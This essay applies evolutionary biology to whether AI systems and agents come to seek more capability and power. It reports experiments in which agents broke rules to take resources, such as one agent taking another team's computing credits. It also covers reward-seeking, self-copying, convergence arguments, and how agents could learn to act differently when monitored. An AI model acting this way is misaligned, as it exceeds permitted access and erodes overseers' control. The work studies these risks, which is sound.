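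Reasoning can also hurt models' performance on tasks where people do better without it. In a 2024 study by Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and others, models had to judge from examples which strings of letters followed a hidden set of rules. People often do worse at this task when they try to put the rules into words. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned before answering, was up to 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o, which answered directly. These were different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

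In such cases ΔB is negative, so a shorter answer is better even with no penalty on reasoning. An agent that reasoned for as long as possible would do worse at these tasks than one that could tell when to stop.

### Choosing how much a model reasons

Many current models let users choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, to follow an instruction that sets their reasoning to low, medium or high, and their reasoning is longer on average at the higher settings. When the firm Artificial Analysis tested leading models in the autumn of 2026, it ran GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

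Higher effort settings can improve results on work that calls for judgement as well as on mathematics. *RAR^2* (2026) compared how a model and human experts graded other models' responses on two benchmarks, including one about health. The model agreed with the experts more often at higher effort settings on both. Whether the improvement justifies the extra computation depends on how much the user values a better judgement. Someone who chooses low effort for a simple question is in effect setting a high λ for it.

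### How training spreads a habit

Biologists have an equation for how selection changes a population's average, and it also describes reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat all the answers a model could give as the population. For a trait that anyone can measure from the answer itself, such as its length, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

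Here, s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers have 2,000 tokens and half have 4,000. If training multiplies the probability of the short answers by 0.9 and the long ones by 1.1, the average length rises from 3,000 to 3,100 tokens. The equation applies whether the long answers became more likely because they were correct more often or because of a bias in the training formula.

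This equation is complete only for traits that stay the same when the model changes. Some traits inside the model need a second term, which accounts for the same answer having more or less of the trait after training.

A trait can spread without affecting the reward, much as brains grew through selection on another trait in González-Forero's model. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, a trait that never affected the reward became more common if it tended to occur in good responses and rarer if it tended to occur in bad ones. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included another person's suggested answer. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned reward. The equation closely tracked changes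 in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model. Reasoning length is the same kind of trait, but the experiment did not measure it.

### Varied training and general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. The paper's main concern is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and acts on that.

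*Physics of RL*, a mathematical sketch of the same idea, helps to explain the prediction. A model can solve each kind of task with a method specific to it or with a general strategy such as reward-seeking. If 1,000 practice attempts all involve one kind of task, the specific method can get up to 1,000 attempts' worth of practice. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each specific method gets at most ten, while the general strategy can still benefit from all 1,000. In the sketch, greater variety therefore favours reward-seeking, provided that skill at it carries over well between tasks and that it starts with an advantage or improves quickly.

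Careful reasoning also works across many tasks, so the same argument suggests that varied training should favour it. Dornhaus's bees fit this pattern, since the cactus specialists rely on inborn rules and the bumblebees on learning.

A penalty on the length of reasoning could reverse this. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking is always compatible with high reward, but excludes such penalties in a footnote. One reader of the post suggested including the resources each skill requires in the model. If a short, specific method gives the right answer, a general strategy that needs thousands of tokens to reach it will score lower once those tokens are penalized. Variety and length penalties therefore have opposite effects, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

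The evidence about reward-seeking is mixed so far. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the rewarded behavior more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so comparing them does not test the prediction directly. The Olmo 3 result does show that reinforcement learning on checkable problems does not always produce a detectable increase in reward-seeking.

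### What the developer decides

Developers set a model's size before training, so during training the model can only reason for longer with the same capacity. This is more like an ape taking time to look into a tube than like apes evolving bigger brains. Developers also choose the problems and often cap the length of answers, as in the *RPO* experiments, which allowed at most 4,096 tokens.

The developer also sets λ, the penalty on reasoning tokens. A chickadee's brain uses energy that the bird needs to survive, so both the brain's benefits and its energy use affect how many descendants the bird leaves. Extra tokens add to the developer's computing bill, but that expense affects the model's training only if the developer includes it in the reward. A model trained at λ = 0 may reason for 8,000 tokens because the reward depends only on accuracy, even if the last 4,000 tokens are a poor use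 of electricity.

Longer reasoning also doesn't show that a model wants to become more capable. *Physics of RL* notes that a model can learn actions that earn high reward without representing the concept of reward. Similarly, training can make long reasoning a habit because long answers were often right, without the model treating greater capability as something to obtain. The hares in the earlier example have long legs for a similar reason. Evidence of seeking would have to come from a model that chose to obtain more capability, for example by acquiring computing power, because it would help with its task.

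## AI agents in use and the demand for more capability

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as write. A model in training has only the capacity its developer gave it, but an agent in use may find ways to get more. It could move its work to a faster computer, save notes for later sessions, use a stronger model or rewrite the software that runs it.

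### What counts as seeking capability

Any of these would count as seeking capability if the agent did it because it was useful, when nobody had asked for it and the task did not call for it. For example, a coding agent is seeking capability if it finds a password and uses it to switch to a more powerful server, but not if it only tests its program on the server it was given.

An agent that suggests improvements because it was instructed to is different from one that seeks them unprompted. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Adam Bien describes an agent that turns podcast transcripts into titles, links and summaries. Bien also built it to report possible improvements. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it files two to six reports per run, and Bien uses them to rewrite its prompts, so the agent improves partly through its own suggestions.

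Seeking capability also differs from resisting shutdown or deceiving a supervisor. An agent that avoids being switched off can keep working, but it does not get better at learning or planning. Researchers often count all these behaviours together as instrumental convergence, so the overall rate may be a poor measure of how often agents seek capability.

### Asking models what they would do

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, which examined whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks grouped by six behaviours a model might show: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing to share human aims, and deception. Another language model judges whether each response shows the behaviour.

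None of the six groups is about becoming more intelligent. Hacking and self-copying come closest, because both could give an agent more computing power. Some prompts also encourage the behaviour they test for. In one, the model has to organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and describe "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the test to 16 versions of an Olmo 3 model from successive stages of its training. After the model learned from worked examples, 25% of its responses showed instrumental behaviour. The rate rose to 38% after a stage that taught the model to prefer better answers, and peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning on checkable problems. By the end of training it had fallen to 12%. In a larger Olmo model, the rate fell from 36%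 after the worked examples to 22% at the end.

The peak is less certain than the fall, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak but 88% at the end. The experiment also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, later versions may have reached the limit more often before describing a plan. That would lower the rate even if the model's tendencies had not changed.

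Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics or programming gives it little incentive to acquire resources. Under the break-even rule, the ΔB of extra resources is close to zero on such problems. The decline fits that explanation, but it does not show how the model would behave on a task where more resources would help.

### Watching what agents do

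A model's description of a plan is weaker evidence than its actions. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office tasks in a simulated computer system. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, the agent had to submit a training job before a deadline and could use a more privileged account than its own. In another, it could take cloud-computing credits from another team. In a third, it could hide notes for its future sessions.

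The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program identified shortcuts mainly from the state of the computer system, so the results did not depend on what the agents wrote about themselves. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

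Each version of the tasks changed the agent's situation in a particular way, and the rates differed widely:

| Situation | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 (1.9%) |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
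| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the most informative because the agents had permission in both cases. They took the shortcut far more often when it helped, which suggests that usefulness was part of the reason. Telling an agent that success was critical made no difference. Blocking the approved route increased shortcut use the most, but even then agents usually didn't take the shortcut.

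The researchers also read the records of the runs in which agents took shortcuts. In most of these runs, the agent had tried the approved route first. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department could sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

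Only a small part of this behaviour could count as seeking greater intelligence. Of the 86 cases, 73 came from three tasks that involved moving credits, overriding maintenance controls and keeping a computer running. The other four tasks, including the ones with the privileged account and the hidden notes, produced 13 cases in 960 runs (1.4%). Even the privileged account would have supplied computing power for the user's training job, not for the agent's own thinking. The hidden notes come closest to cognitive enhancement, but they would have helped only in later sessions.

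None of the seven tasks offered the agent a stronger helper model or a chance to change its own code. A more direct test would openly offer such an upgrade and vary how useful it is and how much the agent must give up for it, as Call varied the effort needed to look into a tube. The models tested are no longer the most capable, so current agents may behave differently. Outside such tests, agents have reportedly taken computing resources that nobody had asked them to use.

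### Agents built to improve themselves

Some agents do change their own code, because their designers gave them that task. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. This is an extreme version of the break-even rule because it requires proof, which is rarely possible for real software.

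*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that uses testing instead of proof to decide which changes to keep. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version and either adds it to the archive or discards it. Better coding skills should also help an agent make the next change to its code, so improvements could build on one another.

The archive lets the system explore many lines of descent at once, including lines that do not start from the best agent so far. This could help with the problem that Fristoe and Botero's medium-brained birds face, because a mediocre agent kept in the archive can still have an excellent descendant.

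Later systems changed other parts of the process. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, a measure that resembles biological fitness. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agents could not alter the procedure that managed the archive and chose the parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure for making improvements and have achieved gains in several fields.

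These systems show that an agent can help make itself more capable, which is relevant to Goal Realization. They provide little evidence for Goal Pursuit, because self-improvement was their assigned task. Similarly, the flies that Mery and Kawecki bred for learning did not choose to be bred for it. An agent assigned another task, such as sorting invoices, would provide evidence for Goal Pursuit if it began rewriting itself to do that task better.

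### Developers pay for capability

Most of the pressure for more capable AI currently comes from people. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Developers also use AI agents for more of the research that leads to the next models.

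METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the test results. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but outsiders cannot check how it reached that figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

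If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that their output would have had to rise four- to ninefold at first, and perhaps tenfold by now. Thomas Kwa (2026) started from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic staff produce and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Both estimates rely on simplified economic models, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his.

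Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. The argument uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, by humans or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If L quadruples and C stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If C also quadruples, progress is four times as fast. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test therefore has a strong reason to buy more computing power for them. On this view, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for research.

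The dispute is also relevant to how useful additional intelligence is. An AI researcher with nowhere to run experiments would gain less from being more intelligent, as would a hominin with nobody to learn from.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Better algorithms lower ΔC for the developer, as a richer diet may have done for hominins, so c* rises and more capability becomes worth building.

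In all these cases, people decide to seek more capability and assign some of the work to AI. If an agent designs a better training method on request, its success does not show that it would have done so for its own reasons.

### Customers also pay for cheapness

A less capable model is sometimes the better one to buy. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download and run, and promoted it as fast and cheap. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own software engineering test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported that Ergo's cost on the test was a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's.

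Which model is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task, so a model ten times as expensive would average $14.10. Let F be the cost of a failed task, such as the time an engineer needs to repair it. The expected total is then

Ergo: 1.41 + 0.35F

Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.15F

The totals are equal when F is about $63. The buyer does better with the stronger model only if failures cost more than that, because otherwise the savings from the weaker model outweigh the cost of its few extra mistakes.

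The gap between the models was wider on Amazon's longest tasks, where Ergo passed about 21% and Opus 5.5 about 60%, so a buyer with long tasks has reason to pay a larger premium for capability. The price difference also varies with the work. When Bien ran the podcast agent on both models, Ergo was only three to five times cheaper. Ergo found 20 verified links, while Opus 5.5 found 32, and Bien judged Opus 5.5 worth its price for that job.

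Commercial competition favours more capable models where mistakes are expensive and cheaper models where they are not. A market with both kinds of buyer can support both kinds of model, much as large-brained and small-brained birds can both survive a harsh winter. But just as demand for fast racehorses gives a horse no reason to train, neither pressure gives a model a reason to become more capable.

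### When an agent would have its own reason

An agent that pursues its task by weighing costs and benefits could still have a reason to seek capability, and the break-even rule suggests when. The length of the task matters because the effort of obtaining an upgrade usually comes first and the benefit arrives bit by bit. Let K be the time it takes to obtain the upgrade, s the time it saves on each step and n the number of steps left. The upgrade is worthwhile if

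n × s > K

Suppose an agent can spend ten minutes building a better search tool that saves half a minute per document. With ten documents left to read, it would lose five minutes overall. With 200 left, it would save 90 minutes. Similarly, another year of study benefits younger people more because they have more time to use what they learn.

An agent that must pay for computing power out of a fixed allowance gives up something else to get more, which raises ΔC. If somebody else pays and the agent's instructions do not mention the expense, ΔC may be close to zero for the agent, as it is for a model trained at λ = 0. But extra computing power also has to be useful. METR has measured how much can be spent on an agent before it becomes more expensive than a human doing the same work. The Decoder reports that individual models, which are no longer the newest, reached this point at a few thousand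 dollars on a project to speed up the training of a small language model. Beyond such a point, an agent would gain more from a better method or a stronger helper than from a larger budget.

An agent also needs access to an upgrade. Most agents in use cannot alter their own trained model, but many can write new tools, save files or start other agents. The office tasks suggest that agents are more likely to take a useful shortcut when the rules permit it or are vague, and most likely when the approved route is blocked. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents whose approved route was blocked took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers gave them an approved way to report the problem, the agents took the shortcut in only four. A reminder of the rules had the same effect.

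An agent gains less from improving itself when it has expert help, as in Bostrom's exception and among breeding ants. If an agent is allowed to pass hard questions to a stronger model or a person, it gains less from getting better at them itself. An agent working alone on an unfamiliar problem would gain more from improving. The effect reverses if the agent is not allowed to use the stronger model, because getting its help would then be a way of seeking capability.

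Competition could do the most to keep the benefit of more intelligence high. An agent that reconciles accounts gains little from more intelligence once it can get the sums right. An agent that trades against other agents, or defends a network from them, has to outperform opponents that may also be improving, so ΔB need not fall as the agent becomes more capable. The tests described here did not include competing agents, so they left out the situation in which an agent would have the strongest reason to keep improving.

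## From natural selection to an agent's own choices

Improving rivals can keep greater capability useful, but rivalry is only one of the conditions under which greater cognition was favoured. Seven conditions recur in the animal cases, and AI systems meet some of them much better than others:

| Condition | Animal case | AI in training | AI in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied problems | Bumblebees learn many kinds of flower, while cactus bees manage with inborn rules | Holds for general models, which practise many kinds of task | Holds for a general assistant, but not for an agent that only sorts invoices |
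| Experience that predicts | Fruit flies evolved better learning when a bitter taste reliably marked the wrong fruit | Holds where a computer can check the answers | Varies, because feedback may be late, rare or misleading |
| Time to recoup the cost | Small animals that predators kill early gain little from a slow-growing brain | Holds for skills the model keeps, but not for efforts that pay off after the reward | Holds on long tasks, or if the agent can keep its notes and tools |
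| An affordable and steady supply | Hibernating mammals, which eat little for months, have smaller brains | Holds unless the developer penalises or caps reasoning | Holds up to the limit of the budget |
| No cheaper substitute | Breeding ants lose brain tissue once nestmates feed and defend them | Holds in part, because a trick that satisfies the grader can replace good reasoning | Often fails, because the agent can ask a person or a stronger model |
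| The means to act on better decisions | Hominins had hands to make tools, and dolphins do not | Holds only for the tools the developer provides | Holds for agents that can run commands, though few can alter their own trained model |
| Improving rivals | Hominins may have had to outwit one another | Holds in part, because answers compete but the pressure ends once all are right | Holds for trading or defending a network, but not for most routine work |

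The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The fly experiments directly tested the value of reliable experience, but the case for rivalry relies on models of extinct hominins whose results differ on how important it was. The lack of one condition can also make the others ineffective. For example, a hibernating marmot has plenty of fat but no food to find.

Developers meet nearly all of the conditions, since they have improving rivals and can spread the cost of a better model over many uses, while an agent that sorts invoices meets few of them. Even if an agent met all seven, that would show only that greater capability would help it, which is Goal Realization, and not that it would try to become more capable.

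### From Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related criticism that arguments for convergence tend to treat an agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal.

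Thorstad also distinguishes Goal Pursuit from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about states. A state can seek power without destroying every competitor, because it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

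A common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will soon deploy many AI agents with undesirable goals, and that such agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad answers that undesirable goals come in degrees. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal but would threaten nobody. The argument works only if the agents hardly mind disempowering humans, or want something else so strongly that it outweighs the harm.

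Thorstad doubts that training will produce such agents, because the known failures mostly involve very simple systems. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

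That answer is limited evidence because GPT-4o is an old model and only described what it would do. A model can also understand what people value without giving it much weight. Training made the key collector pursue keys for their own sake, even though they were only a means to open chests. Similarly, if extra computing power were often useful in training, an agent might come to seek it even where it was useless, much as starlings give up food for information they cannot use. This kind of Goal Pursuit would not require any reasoning about means and ends.

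The bank robbery is also a better analogy for seeking power over other people than for cognitive enhancement. An agent can often become more capable without harming anyone, as a person can by taking an evening class, so its other goals give it less reason not to. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit than against the modest claim that agents will sometimes seek to become more capable.

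### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from a similar distinction. A billion dollars would help him, but he is unlikely to try to earn it, because he values the money less than the time it would take. He also describes an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to improve its mind first, because that would delay the milk.

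Some people reply that such improvements would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. But how long an upgrade takes depends partly on physical facts. An agent that can upgrade in a second has more time left for its task than one that upgrades slowly, whatever the task is.

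Gallow then asks how a superintelligent agent would choose if its desires were random. In the model, every possible outcome has a value, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow assumes that no outcome is likely to be better than another, that values are as likely to fall above the average as below it, and that each outcome's value is independent of the others. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If its only options were to improve itself or not, it would have a 50% chance of preferring to improve itself.

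With three or more acts, some choices become more likely than others. An act with a certain outcome is worth whatever that outcome is worth, which may be very high or very low. An act with many possible outcomes is worth an average of them, and averages tend to be less extreme. If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the spread of an act's expected value is

spread = σ × √(Σp²)

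where p is the probability of each outcome. The spread is σ for an act with one certain outcome and half of that for an act with four equally likely outcomes. The best act on a list is therefore more likely to be one that leaves little to chance, though so is the worst.

Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day for five days and can take only one. The first prize is its favourite one time in five, so it waits on the first day four times in five. The third bias is towards keeping an agent's present desires, because if they change, it may later choose something it does not want now.

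Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. An agent cannot fully predict what it will choose once it is more intelligent, so enhancement may leave more to chance, which would make the agent slightly less likely to choose it. Even a bias towards a choice need not make that choice likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

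The assumption of unrelated values is the most doubtful part of the model. An agent that wants paperclips should value two worlds with equally many paperclips about equally, whether or not it improved its reasoning to make them. In his main results, Gallow treats these as different outcomes with unrelated values, and so gives little weight to enhancement as a more reliable way to reach the same end. He defends the assumption by arguing that real agents may care how they reach a result. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for example, might not want to interrupt its calculations to gain resources.

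### When power is attractive by default

The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the thesis more support in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probabilities over outcomes, and counts cognitive enhancement as a way to increase it. His agents also have randomly chosen goals, but they care only about final outcomes, not how they reach them.

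Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. An upgrade would let it raise the chance of its chosen outcome to 70%, leaving 15% for each of the others. Unless it values all three outcomes equally, it does better with the upgrade. Tarsney proves a general version of this result. An agent with random goals is almost certain to choose an upgrade that widens its options in every direction. It is more likely than not to choose an upgrade that only adds some options and removes none.

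Such an agent will also accept some risk to get the upgrade. If its favourite outcome is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, the upgrade raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.7, so it would accept up to about a 29% chance of ending up with nothing. If its second choice were worth 0.9, it would accept only about a 13% chance, because it would already expect to do fairly well without the upgrade.

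Good's theorem fits this framework because free information never removes an option. A mental improvement that only lets an agent learn more from the evidence it already has doesn't remove options either. But real upgrades usually take time or resources, so they remove some options while adding others. Tarsney acknowledges that agents will rarely face choices as clear as those in his first results.

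He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a chance of one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally always avoids the hated one with the first ability, but only five times in six with the second. An agent that cares about just one outcome gets it one time in three with the first ability and half the time with the second. Mental abilities can be hard to rank for the same reason, as durable memory and quick relearning are in chickadees.

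Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which makes almost any goal easier to achieve. This resembles Bostrom's special case of an agent that could become the first superintelligence. The thesis predicts much less in a world with many powerful competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent may want.

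Arguments that count possible goals have a further weakness. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards in a mathematical model, keeping options open is at least as likely to be the best choice as giving them up. They inferred that agents would tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland. If an intelligent agent would instead see that these states are much alike, the number of states does not reliably predict what it will do.

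Thorstad adds that we can learn little about an agent's goals from the goals it could have had. For example, it is not just luck that someone helping an old woman across the street has no wish to rob her. The same objection applies to Tarsney's random agents, and Tarsney says he has not shown that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. His best reply is that if developers cannot be confident which goals training has produced, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

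### Natural selection or domestication

The goals of real AI systems depend on how people develop them, and researchers disagree about whether that process is more like natural selection or animal breeding. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI systems because they vary, later systems keep features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He predicts that companies and armed forces will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and will gradually let these agents make more decisions.

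Hendrycks expects agents with weaker restrictions to win this competition because they have more options. An agent that must never break the law will sometimes lose to one that only has to avoid getting caught. Agents that gain power and keep themselves running should also do better. Capability should rise quickly, because companies will copy designs more capable than their own, and many generations of AI could pass in minutes.

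Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets these minimal conditions for natural selection, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and they regard AI as domesticated because people decide which systems to build, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. Market competition need not make a technology more dangerous, since aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers.

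Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for deadliness, just as people have bred some dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, but thinks instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected.

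Both views predict more capable AI, but they differ more about its motives. On the domestication view, capability rises if developers want it to, and Boudry and Friederich note that developers have strong incentives to build more powerful systems. Hendrycks expects successful agents to seek power for themselves, while Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect this unless people select for it or lose control of the AI systems' reproduction.

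Natural selection alone would not guarantee that agents become more capable. It has left grouse with small brains. Among AI systems that copied themselves freely, a simple program that needed little computing power might outnumber one that reasoned well. Hendrycks's prediction depends on buyers preferring the most effective agents, but Amazon's Ergo shows that some companies also compete on price.

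Farm animals are a poor guide to capability for the opposite reason. Pig breeders wanted meat and large litters, and pigs' brains probably became smaller, whereas AI developers deliberately select for cognitive ability. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this difference could weaken human control. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals. Greater cognitive ability, by contrast, may make an AI harder to control.

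Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people are in charge, because developers must judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. If an agent passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or as many as about 300 failures a day at a million daily uses. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. These experiments show that AI systems may be able to escape a breeder's control, but not that natural selection is already shaping them.

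In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. An agent that can start copies of itself only on servers its developer controls would be hard to place in either category.

### Foresight, copying and control

Whichever comparison is better, AI development differs from evolution in ways that could make capability either more or less attractive. One difference is that an engineer, or an agent able to redesign itself, has foresight and could replace a whole design at once, avoiding the harmful intermediate steps that may have kept some birds' brains small.

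An agent with foresight can also see reasons to refuse an upgrade. In the example with three outcomes, the agent would accept a risk of up to about 29% of ending up with nothing. The same limit would apply if the risk were that the upgrade would replace the agent's goal and leave the original goal unfulfilled. Gallow's bias towards keeping present desires therefore counts against any enhancement that might change them.

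An agent's forecasts can also be wrong. Selection acts on how many descendants animals actually leave, while an agent may seek a useless upgrade or refuse a helpful one because it misjudges the benefit, much as the Dominican schoolboys underestimated the value of staying at school.

Copying can also make an improvement worthwhile for a developer when it would not be for a single agent. A chickadee can pass on the genes behind a good memory only to its young, but a developer can copy an improved model onto thousands of computers. Suppose a better training method costs $10 million to develop and saves one cent per task. It pays for itself after a billion tasks, which no single agent would ever perform but many copies could complete together.

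However, each copy still takes compute to run, and if the improved model needs more reasoning tokens, every copy uses them. Easy copying can also weaken an agent's reason to improve itself. If a better model or tool will soon be available, the agent may do better to wait for it, much as some animals save effort by copying their neighbours.

The largest difference may be that people can control how much an AI agent spends on computing power, while no one limits how many seeds a wild chickadee gathers. An agent that does not pay for its computing power may want more of it than the task is worth, but the people who do pay have good reason to set budgets, restrict access and train agents not to take extra resources.

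Training against acquisition works only if developers detect it often enough. Let g be the extra reward an agent gets by taking computing power without permission, F the penalty if its developer notices and q the chance of being noticed. Training discourages the behaviour if

q × F > g

If g is 0.2 and F is 1, training rewards the behaviour on average when the developer notices fewer than one case in five.

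Boudry and Friederich argue that an agent would hide selfish aims during training only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Müller and colleagues answer that deception can emerge from training or evolution, and would give AI systems more influence over people. The inequality suggests how deception could emerge without any selfish aim at the start. If an agent sometimes took extra computing power, both when its developer was watching and when nobody was, training would discourage the behavior when it was watched and strengthen it when it was not.
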